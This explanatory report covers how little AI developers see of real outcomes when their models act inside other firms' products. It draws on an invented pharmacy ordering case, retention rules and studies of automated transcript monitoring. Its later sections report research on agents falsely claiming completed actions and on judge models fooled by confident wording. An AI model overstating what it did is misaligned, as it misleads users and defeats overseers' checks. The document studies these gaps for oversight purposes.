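# What AI developers can and cannot see of real-world outcomes when their models run in other companies' products and agents

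## Who stands between a model's output and its effects

Developers of large language models, which generate text in response to text, often sell access to other companies, which build products on the models. A bank's chat assistant, a law firm's email sorter and a shop's system for reordering stock can all run on a model that another company trained. The developer's computers receive the model's input and produce its output. The effects, such as a refund, a deleted file or a delivery, occur on other companies' systems or in the physical world, and the developer usually gets no report of them. The visibility gap is the difference between what the developer's records show and what happened.

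### The parties

The *developer* is the company that trains the model and sells or releases it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An *integrator* builds a product on a developer's model, and an *operator* is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The *user* is the person who types the instruction or reads the answer, typically a member of the operator's staff or one of its customers. An *infrastructure provider*, a cloud company that hosts models and sells access to them, often sits between the integrator and the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among these services. An *affected third party* is anyone outside these firms whom the system's actions reach. Third parties usually have no contract with any of the firms and may not know that a model was involved.

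One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on them, so in that product it is both developer and integrator. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), several companies may also work in sequence or in parallel between developer and user, much as in manufacturing supply chains. These companies are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, and no single party controls the whole chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while downstream firms are better placed to understand the context. The developer is therefore often the company best able to diagnose a model's mistake, but also the furthest from its consequences.

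Sources use different terms for these parties, which causes some confusion. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the party that uses an AI system "under its authority", roughly the operator, and excludes people who use a system in their private lives. Its "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, in many cases the integrator. Anthropic uses "operators" for companies that build on its models, which are integrators as defined above. Even with settled definitions, it can be hard to identify the parties in a given case. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies the Act's categories to each case. Its coding scheme has one label for parties that the source material describes but doesn't name, such as "a US regional bank", and another for parties about whom the material gives nothing useful.

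### How an agent acts

An integrator's software sends text to the model and gets text back through an API (application programming interface), a connection between programs. Each message to the model is called a request. If the product only answers questions, the developer's computers finish their work when they send the answer, and any effect depends on what a person does with it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it do things such as run code or send messages. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The integrator's request lists the available tools, with the name, description and inputs of each. To use one, the model outputs a *tool call*, a structured piece of text with the tool's name and the inputs filled in. The integrator's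 software runs the database query or sends the email, then returns the resulting text, called the *tool result*, to the model in a second request. The model generates either another tool call or a final answer, and this repeats until it makes no more tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, as does AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, which is for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

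Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and for these it sees both the call and the result directly. But it says customers define and run the tools behind the vast majority of this traffic.

The design of the loop limits what can reach the developer. The model receives a description of each tool but not its code, so a tool called "send reminder" might send one message or ten thousand. The integrator also chooses the wording of the tool result. OpenAI's guide leaves the format open, so the result could be structured data, an error code or a plain sentence. The guide also advises integrators not to make the model fill in anything the software already has. For example, if the software has the order number, the refund tool should take no inputs and the code should add the number. This is sensible because it prevents the model from getting the number wrong, but it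 can also leave the developer with a refund call that doesn't show which order it was for.

A *session* is all the requests that belong to one piece of work, and its *transcript* is the stored text (instructions, outputs, tool calls and tool results). Anthropic reports that it can group requests into sessions for Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to do so for its public API, even though each new request usually repeats the conversation so far. An integrator may open a new conversation for every sub-task, or split a job among several agents, without telling the developer that the pieces belong together.

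### An invented case: 500 boxes where 50 would do

In an invented example, a pharmacy runs a stock agent bought from a small software company, which uses an AI developer's model through the developer's API. The pharmacy needs 50 boxes of an antibiotic for the month. Its stock system counts strips, ten to a box, but the wholesaler's order form counts boxes.

On Monday the pharmacist types an instruction to reorder whatever will run out this month. The integrator's software adds its own standing instructions and descriptions of two tools, one that looks up stock and one that places orders, and sends everything to the model. The model first outputs a call to the stock tool, which returns a line for the antibiotic with 500 under "needed" and no unit. The model then outputs a call to the order tool for 500 boxes. The integrator's software passes this order to the wholesaler, whose system replies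 "order accepted". Based on that reply, the model tells the pharmacist that the antibiotic is on its way.

On Wednesday a van brings 500 boxes, which expire in five weeks. The pharmacy dispenses its usual 50 and pays a contractor to destroy the other 450, because the wholesaler does not take medicines back. Then the pharmacy complains to the software company, where an engineer finds the missing unit and adds it.

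| Step | Who holds a record | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pharmacy, integrator | The text, once the integrator's software sends it on |
| Model request | Integrator, developer | Instructions, tool descriptions, conversation so far |
| Tool call for 500 boxes | Integrator, developer | The item and the quantity |
| "Order accepted" | Wholesaler, integrator | Those two words, if another request follows |
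| Delivery | Wholesaler, pharmacy | Nothing |
| Waste | Pharmacy, disposal contractor | Nothing |
| Complaint | Pharmacy, integrator | Nothing, unless the integrator passes it on |

Whether the developer keeps the data it receives depends on the contract and on the channel through which the integrator bought access. If it keeps everything, the transcript shows a required stock level of 500, an order for 500 and a confirmation. A reader who didn't know the pharmacy would probably think the job had been done well. Even the confirmation might have been missing, because the developer receives a tool result only if the integrator's software includes it in the next request. If the software had shown "order accepted" directly to the pharmacist and stopped there, the developer's copy would end at the tool call.

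The record can also make things look worse than they were. If the integrator had put an approval screen between the tool call and the wholesaler, and the pharmacist had changed 500 to 50, nothing would have gone wrong that month, but the developer's record could still contain a tool call for 500 boxes. In its study of agents, Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that appears to run on its own may have a human reviewer downstream whom Anthropic cannot observe.

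The order could also affect people whom no step in the table covers. If it emptied the wholesaler's shelf, a pharmacy across town might have had to send a patient away. The wholesaler has both pharmacies' orders on file but no particular reason to think an AI agent placed one of them, and the patient knows only that the medicine was out of stock.

### Output, action and outcome

A developer might know three different things about that Monday. The *output* is the text the model produced, here the tool call for 500 boxes. The *action* is what other software did in response, which was to place an order with the wholesaler. The *outcome* is what changed in the world because of the output, whether or not any record shows it. Here it includes 450 boxes of spoiled medicine, the money the pharmacy spent on them and perhaps a patient who went home without treatment. When the model runs on the developer's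 own servers, the developer produces the output itself, but what it knows about the action and the outcome depends on what somebody else sends back.

Sometimes no one sends the developer enough information to confirm that an action even took place. Anthropic found API calls in which Claude ordered financial trades, some of which could have been simulations, and wrote that it had "no way to determine" whether anyone had executed them.

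A tool result can help show whether an action took place, but only within limits. A web server can reply with code 202 when it has accepted a request but does not yet know whether it will complete it. According to *202 Accepted*, a short explainer for programmers, the specification describes this reply as intentionally non-committal, and the protocol has no standard way to report later whether the request succeeded. An "accepted" order may therefore only be in a queue. Even if the wholesaler has a firm order and a van to deliver it, the reply confirms the action but gives no information about the outcome, because the wholesaler's system would have sent the same reply to an order for 50.

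People who test agents already distrust the transcript as evidence of what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent whose final message reports that a flight is booked, and recommends checking the database for the reservation. An engineering article from Salesforce, a business-software company, likewise recommends verifying refunds in the billing system rather than the chat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) extends this caution to tool calls, because a call can match a test's reference answer without showing that anyone authorised the action or that the system reached the desired final state.

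This is good practice, but it would not have caught the mistake in the antibiotics order. Anthropic's article uses "outcome" to mean the final state of the test environment, in effect what the database contains when the agent stops. In the pharmacy case, the wholesaler's database contains a genuine order for 500 boxes, and the agent's message to the pharmacist matches it. Finding the mistake requires knowing beforehand that the right number was 50. Test designers know the right answers because they write them along with the tasks, but a developer looking at live traffic from thousands of businesses usually doesn't.

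Years of heavy use without a known disaster are evidence that a developer's models are safe only if the developer would have learned of a disaster. That is a fair assumption for a catastrophe that makes headlines and plainly involves the developer's model. It fails for the pharmacy, because the complaint goes no further than the software company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) found no mechanisms for reporting harms to the model's provider, even when people had complained to the company that built the application. Five years later, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST, still described information sharing as immature. It cites the 2024 edition of an index of developers' transparency for the point that developers do not know how customers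 use a model unless a deployer gathers that information and shares it. One workshop participant objected that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The pharmacy's expired antibiotics are unlikely to get any, so unless the software company wrote to the developer, the developer would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

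## What developers can see in each kind of deployment

The software company in the pharmacy example bought its model through the developer's API on ordinary terms. If the company had got its model another way, the developer would have had a fuller record of that Monday, a thinner one or none. The usual channels, ordered from most to least visible to the developer, are its own product, its direct API, the same API under a zero data retention agreement, its model resold by a cloud company, and weights that anyone can download. This order holds under ordinary terms, but not for Anthropic's strongest models, for which the company has set different terms since June 2026.

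### The developer's own product

A developer that also writes the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can record events that never appear in a model request, such as a user pressing stop, rejecting a proposed edit or coming back an hour later to ask for a repair. If the developer had sold the stock agent itself, it could have known whether orders passed through an approval screen before reaching the wholesaler and whether the pharmacist changed 500 to 50. The complaint would have gone to its own support desk, but the developer still would not have had the contractor's bill for destroying the medicine.

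Business customers can narrow this view. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations choose how long OpenAI keeps their data.

Automated monitoring is separate from storage. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings where people and organisations outside the company use them. Its monitors look for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's wording implies that some outside use has no such monitor.

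### The direct API

Through the API, the developer receives the requests and nothing else from the integrator's application. OpenAI describes two kinds of records, abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud"). OpenAI uses them to enforce its usage rules and by default keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or other people from harm. Application state is data that a feature needs to work, such as a stored conversation that the next request continues.

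The amount of application state depends on which features the integrator uses. OpenAI keeps a conversation stored through one feature until the customer deletes it, while an ordinary chat request usually leaves no application state. Its speech transcription service leaves neither application state nor an abuse log. If a telephone agent built on that service transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and passes the text to a language model, the developer's log contains "fifty" but no audio to check it against.

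Some consequences also take longer than thirty days to appear. The surplus antibiotics were due to expire in five weeks. If the pharmacy complained only when it had to destroy them, a developer on OpenAI's schedule would normally have already deleted its abuse log of the order.

### The API under zero data retention

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Customers need approval first, and they must ensure that their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

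OpenAI's zero data retention agreements have exceptions. Some API features store application state even when an agreement is in force. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review regardless of the contract. After written notice, OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. It may then either keep the content encrypted and bar human review unless the law requires it, or keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it where this is needed to investigate or prevent severe risks.

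OpenAI also still logs administrative events on the account, such as changes to users and access keys, and treats usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. In the pharmacy example, the developer would know roughly that the software company had sent some requests on Monday and what they cost.

Automated misuse checks still run, but OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. Someone who splits an attack on a computer network into many harmless-looking questions may therefore pass every check. To address this, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. An option still under development at the time would instead keep it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer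 controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses.

Software still has to read the text to produce that signal, so the privacy gain is that OpenAI's employees don't read it. The system adds almost nothing to OpenAI's knowledge of outcomes, because its signals concern misuse and the pharmacist's case didn't involve any.

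### Resale through a cloud platform

Here the customer sends its requests to a cloud company such as Amazon, which hosts the developer's model. InfoQ (2026) reports that for every earlier Claude model on Amazon Bedrock, the data stayed inside Amazon's systems and the developer never saw it. That assurance helped Bedrock pass customers' procurement and legal reviews. This channel matters more as more developers use it. OpenAI now sells its leading models on Bedrock too, and claims to be growing faster there than any other provider.

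Anthropic changed the arrangement in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models it considers risky enough to need extra safeguards, and by late November it listed six. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Automated systems review the stored data by default. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, which is also what led OpenAI to Private Safety Processing.

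Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Under the standard rule, Anthropic receives more data from a bank's use of Fable 5 through Amazon than it retains from the same bank's use of an older Claude model through Anthropic's own API with zero data retention.

Anthropic has since relaxed its data retention requirement, though less than the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The arrangement is a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping the monitoring data in customer-controlled cloud storage. In the meantime, Anthropic still runs its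 real-time classifiers on all traffic and can withdraw the arrangement.

The existing terms still apply to all Claude models except the six listed. An agent that manages pharmacy stock would hardly need one of those six, so if it ran through a cloud company, the model's developer would probably still see nothing.

### Downloadable weights

Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published model weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, and requests then go to that person's or company's machines. The developer doesn't receive these requests, so it cannot store them or check them for misuse. It can train the model to refuse certain requests before release, but others can weaken those refusals with further training.

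A developer may be able to count downloads of a model's weights, but the count doesn't show how many people use the model. One download can serve a single hobbyist or a product with a million users, and people can share copies. The developer also can't reliably warn everyone who runs a faulty version. When a cloud company hosts the weights, that company holds any records that exist.

| Channel | What the developer keeps | For how long | Who at the developer may read it | Automated misuse checks |
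|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own product | Conversations, plus whatever events the application records | Depends on the product; qualifying business customers choose | Depends on the product's terms | Yes, in most settings by OpenAI's account |
| Direct API (OpenAI's default) | Prompts, responses, classifier outputs; stored conversations for some features | Logs up to 30 days, with exceptions; some stored data until deletion | Staff, since the default terms lack the bar on review that special terms include | Yes |
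| API with zero data retention (OpenAI) | Account, usage and billing records | Content gone after processing, with exceptions | No one, apart from cases such as suspected child abuse images | Yes, on single interactions; checks across interactions on offer |
| Cloud resale, earlier Claude models on Bedrock | No prompts or outputs | Not applicable | No one | None that show the developer any content |
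| Cloud resale, Anthropic's listed models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days by default | Automated review by default | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing from use | Not applicable | No one | None by the developer |

### Why customers ask for less

Customers have good reasons to want these limits. A request to a business agent can contain unreleased source code or a patient's diagnosis, and each extra copy could be stolen or demanded by a court. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not apply to API customers with zero data retention, but a promise to delete data after 30 days gave no such protection.

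European data protection law also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and a hospital cannot easily explain why the AI developer behind its software should keep patient records for a month. Law firms must also protect privilege, the rule that keeps confidential advice between lawyer and client out of an opponent's hands. Sharing the advice with outsiders can put that protection at risk, so a stored copy worries a law firm even if nobody opens it. According to CX Today, banks, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt Anthropic's new models under the 30-day rule, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of them.

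These limits only modestly reduce what the developer can learn about outcomes. The retention rules are aimed at misuse, which often leaves traces in text, but the pharmacy's order looked fine in the text. A stored transcript would help mainly after a complaint, when an engineer wants to see what the model received, and the integrator may have its own copy to send. The main loss is that the developer can't search across customers. With one complaint and no stored traffic, it can't check whether missing units have misled stock agents at other companies, and no one else is in a position to check that.

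### Analysis without reading transcripts

Developers have looked for ways to learn from stored conversations without having staff read them. One example is Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. A language model summarizes aspects of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and another automated check looks for remaining private details. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups that remain.

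Showing analysts only groups of similar conversations above a minimum size works well for common uses. An analyst can learn that many people use a model to debug web pages, or notice a large and unexpected use. But this method hides most rare events. Suppose an analyst takes a million conversations and sets the minimum group size at 1,000 (both figures are invented). A fault that affects one conversation in 5,000 would occur 200 times. Even if those 200 conversations formed their own group, it would be too small for the analyst to see.

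Such mistakes probably would not land in a single group anyway. The summary "asks an agent to reorder medicines" describes the pharmacy's request as well as thousands of requests that went fine, and it would probably leave out the detail that matters, that the order was for 500 instead of 50. Requiring a minimum number of accounts can also hide repeated mistakes in API traffic. An integrator may send all its customers' requests through one account, so a system that requires many accounts will discard the group even if the integrator's product makes the same mistake a thousand times.

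A lower minimum group size would reveal more, but a group of three conversations from one small town might identify the people in it. Rao and colleagues call this problem the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", a term they credit to Clio's designers. The designers also caution that patterns found with Clio may not generalise to other AI systems, whose capabilities and users may differ. Clio also cannot summarise conversations that its developer never receives, so a developer that relied on it would know most about the channels it already sees best.

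### What developers disclose and what practitioners report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores leading developers on how much they publish about their models. The developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in the 2024 edition, which Rao and colleagues cited when discussing how developers depend on others to learn about downstream use.

The current edition, from 2025, put the average score at 40. It found companies especially opaque about training data, computing power, how people use their models after release, and what effects follow. The average fell partly because the new edition added indicators, including some on usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. The index measures disclosure, so a low score cannot show how much a company knows internally. A developer that studies its customers closely but publishes nothing would score as badly on these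 points as one that knows nothing about them.

The workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report for NIST give a closer view of what practitioners know, though the remarks are anonymous and show only which problems people raised, not how common each one is. The report also quotes a study that found developers, hosts and providers each hold "only partial information" for monitoring. One workshop participant said their organisation could not see how trustworthy third-party applications were or how they used "our data". This participant seems to have been a customer, which suggests that suppliers and customers each lack information about the other.

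Contracts and law can prevent an integrator from sharing data with the model's developer even when both want to. Another source notes that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. An integrator that wanted to show the developer what went wrong might first need permission from the customer whose data is in the transcript.

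Even the operator cannot see some uses of AI at work. Participants described employees who have an approved AI tool but put certain questions to a service on their personal accounts. If a pharmacist did this to work out the month's order, the developer might well have the conversation, stored as a private chat, while the pharmacy and its software company had no record that a model was involved.

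## Judging consequences from tool calls and transcripts

Even when a developer keeps its customers' transcripts, there are far too many for its staff to read, and privacy commitments often prevent them from doing so. The usual method is to have a second model read the stored text and answer set questions about it, such as how much harm an action could do or whether a person was involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own internal agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Anthropic can ask its own engineers what happened next, but with a customer's agent, a developer may have only the second model's labels.

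### One tool call and its labels

In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic had Claude label individual tool calls. For each one, Claude read the call, the integrator's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. For the pharmacy's order of 500 boxes, when 50 would have been enough, Claude would read the request to reorder whatever will run out, the stock line with 500 under "needed", and the call to the order tool.

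Claude then scores the risk from 1 to 10, where 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A routine order for a common medicine might get a 3. Claude scores autonomy on the same scale, giving low scores to agents that follow explicit instructions and high scores to agents that operate independently. The pharmacist asked for a reorder but left the items and quantities to the agent, so its autonomy might get a 5. These scores are invented, like the pharmacy.

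Judging from the text, a person was apparently involved, because a pharmacist typed the request. The order can probably be undone, because buyers can often cancel or return an order and the text does not mention that this wholesaler refuses returned medicines. A developer that also wanted to rate success would need the next request, which contains the words "order accepted", and would probably rate the order a success.

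These are all sensible readings of the text, and together they describe a low-risk, supervised, reversible and successful order. A very careful labeller might have noticed that the 500 had no unit. But many stock systems leave out units without causing trouble, so flagging them all would produce mostly false alarms.

Software then groups similar calls, much as Clio does with conversations, and averages the scores in each group, so the pharmacy's order would again be hidden among ordinary ones. Even a perfect risk score would not record the loss, because it measures what an action could lead to and stays the same whether or not the harm occurs.

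### Anthropic's sample of public API traffic

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude labeled 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

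That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, in a sample that is presumably a small part of total traffic. A share this small depends heavily on the labeller's error rate. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible call in 200 as irreversible (an invented rate), those errors would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000. Missed irreversible calls, probably including the antibiotics order, would lower the figure.

The groups of tool calls with the highest average risk included those that planted code to steal access keys (6.0), moved sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories (4.8) and retrieved patients' medical records (4.4). Some groups scored high on autonomy but low on risk, such as calls by agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit (autonomy 7.7, risk 2.2) or sent meeting reminders (7.6 and 1.7). Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for scoring and considers the scores more meaningful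 for comparing actions than in absolute terms. Claude rated retrieving medical records as riskier than trading cryptocurrency, but the scores don't mean that retrieving records is twice as dangerous.

Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, a coding agent that makes hundreds of them as it edits one file after another weighs far more in the averages than the pharmacy's agent, which made two. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to test and review. The averages are therefore weaker evidence about medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work may take much more effort.

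Claude judged that a human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's likely explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. But Claude estimated both the complexity and the human involvement, so part of the gap could come from the labelling. If Claude mistakes stray human text for supervision more often in simple tasks, the real difference is smaller.

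The API data has another weakness that more labelling would not fix. Nothing reliably links requests into sessions, so Anthropic judged each call separately and could not reconstruct how actions combine. If an agent paid ten modest refunds to the same account, the study would include at most ten separate refunds and would miss their combined effect.

In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a task from start to finish and see when the user stepped in. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone.

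The clearest sign of failure in this data is an interruption that contains a correction. If the pharmacist had typed "boxes, not strips" while the agent was still working, a developer with linked sessions would have had a record of both the mistake and its cause. Even Claude Code sessions don't show every failure, because a fault in a program may appear only when people start using it, long after the session has ended. Anthropic also cautions that its findings from Claude Code may not hold in other fields, since people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering.

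### Why the errors run both ways

Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels by hand. When Claude labelled a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a human when there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even when nobody is supervising the agent, such as when the agent moderates users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound.

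That bound accounts only for Claude's mistakes in reading the text, not for people who don't appear in it, such as a pharmacist who checks every order on a separate approval screen. The true share of calls with a human involved could therefore be lower or higher than 73%.

| What the text shows | What may have happened | How it looks to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An order for a financial trade, with no person in sight | Staff reviewed it elsewhere, or the trade was a simulation | Riskier than it was |
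| A call that copies out confidential data | A security team was running a test | Riskier than it was |
| A person's message in the conversation | The agent was moderating the message, and nobody was supervising | Safer than it was |
| "Order accepted" | The quantity was wrong | Safer than it was |
| An unusual use by a handful of customers | Anything | Absent, because small groups are dropped |

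Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests. It can't confirm this directly because privacy constraints prevent its staff from inspecting the underlying calls, so it validated the labels against internal data where it could.

These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different calls. A false alarm is also more likely to be corrected. If a call looks like theft, the developer has a reason to ask the customer, who can explain that it was a test. Nobody has a reason to ask about an order that Claude labelled low-risk and reversible. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had misread some alerts about its own agents because it took an agent's failure to find information as a sign that the agent had made no outside contact.

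### Success as a model rates it

Risk labels don't show whether the agent did the job. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), part of Anthropic's recurring study of how people use Claude, tried to measure that too. The team sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude then assessed whether it had completed each task.

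By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records. On Claude.ai the rate was 78% for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. It was also lower for tasks that would take a person longer.

The team checked its Claude.ai ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which Anthropic had permission to read because users had submitted feedback on them. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic data. A simple question about success matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. Appel and colleagues are confident that the measures point in the right direction but caution against treating any of them as exact.

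In this check, the researcher judged success from the transcript, as Claude did, so their agreement shows that Claude reads a transcript much as a person does. It does not show whether the task actually succeeded, and a larger sample would not change that. The researcher and Claude would probably both have rated the pharmacy's order a success.

Appel and colleagues suggest that people on Claude.ai may do better because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes along the way. Some of the gap could also come from the API records, each of which is one request with its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer job. If a record contains only the pharmacy agent's call to the stock tool, no order has gone out yet, and a labeller might reasonably mark the task as incomplete. The 49% figure could therefore be too low because it counts unfinished steps as failures, but it also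 misses failures that happened later, which could make it too high.

People have still drawn large conclusions from these ratings. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company reduced its estimate of AI's effect on productivity after the analysis. The headline calls the ratings "real-world failure rates", although they are Claude's judgments from text. In the index's March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely than newer ones to get successful responses. In its agent study, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks, again as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

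Comparisons like these can still be valid when the labeller makes mistakes, provided it is equally wrong about both groups. That assumption is shaky when the groups are different model versions. If a newer model writes more convincing final messages, its rated success could rise without any improvement in its work.

The index's June edition partly addressed this. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it added a survey, linking about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. Of these people, 86% reported gains in the speed of their work and 69% in its quality. They know what happened after the session, which a transcript doesn't show. But they were rating their own productivity, and Anthropic matched their answers only to sessions in its own products, so a pharmacist who uses another company's stock agent would not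 show up as a user of that agent.

### False reports of completion

An agent usually ends with a message about what it has done, and anyone who judges success from the transcript is likely to give that message a lot of weight. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the actual state of the system in 9,876 runs of a customer-service test. Models from eight families handled simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and a program checked at the end of each run whether the system had reached the correct state.

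The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's final message reported an action that had not happened, such as a refund with no record in the database. In 753 (44%), the agent acknowledged that it could not complete the task, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and a manual check of 200 agreed with his labels in 91.5% of cases. False claims occurred in 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in that reasoning it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

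These percentages are shares of failed runs only, so they make false claims sound more common than they are. Across all 9,876 runs, the 616 false claims come to about 6%. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, around 93% of the claims would be true, which makes an agent's report decent evidence that the job is done. It isn't enough for a company that handles thousands of refunds, because the customers in the other 7% would be waiting for money that nobody had sent.

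Advani also examined a test in which agents operated personal apps such as email and payments and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o. Advani excluded two agent designs because they recorded success every time they finished, regardless of what had happened.

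False claims made up just under half of the failures with simulated airline and retail customers, but only 3% with telecom customers. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani treats the idea that this prevented false claims as a hypothesis, because he had only one such setting and it also differed from the others in other ways.

Results from robotics are consistent with this. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control a robot and had to declare whether they had succeeded without seeing an independent checker's verdict. Across three set-ups, the agents' claims of success were correct in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 cases. The agents had camera images and contact readings, which are much better evidence than the words "order accepted". The samples are also small, and moving objects is very different from processing refunds.

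Agents can also fail to report a success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that act in a physical setting, one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. Mostly it kept moving around. In other runs, the agent reported success after making no progress, either because the model misjudged the situation or because it used the report as a default way to stop. A developer that relied on the final reports would have misclassified both kinds of run.

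A coding agent's report can be false even when every step in the transcript looks fine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it classified, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent had accomplished. In one case the agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a different place from the one the user's pending request pointed to, so the work never reached its destination. In another, the agent updated a form, confirmed that the program still built and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still worked the old way.

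Users find some of these mistakes, though often late. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which drew on users' accounts of failures, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. People who write about agents online probably had worse experiences than most, so the 10.3% can't be used as a failure rate. If a user describes a problem on Reddit, the developer will learn of it only if someone at the company reads the post and can connect it to a model.

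### Whether a second model notices

If an agent falsely reports success, the labelling model has to notice. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several ways of asking the question. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct result.

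The judges' ratings depended mostly on the agent's tone. They rated transcripts with phrases like "successfully" as more complete, whether or not the action had happened. Among failed runs, they rated failure as more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely claimed success. A developer that measured success with such judges would score its models higher for overclaiming than for admitting a problem. The judges tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

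A much simpler program did better. Advani trained it to recognise patterns of words in runs whose real result he knew, and it scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it could send 10% of runs to a person for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of its alarms were false. It lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on runs with airline customers and tested it on runs with retail customers, or vice versa. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field restored most of that accuracy.

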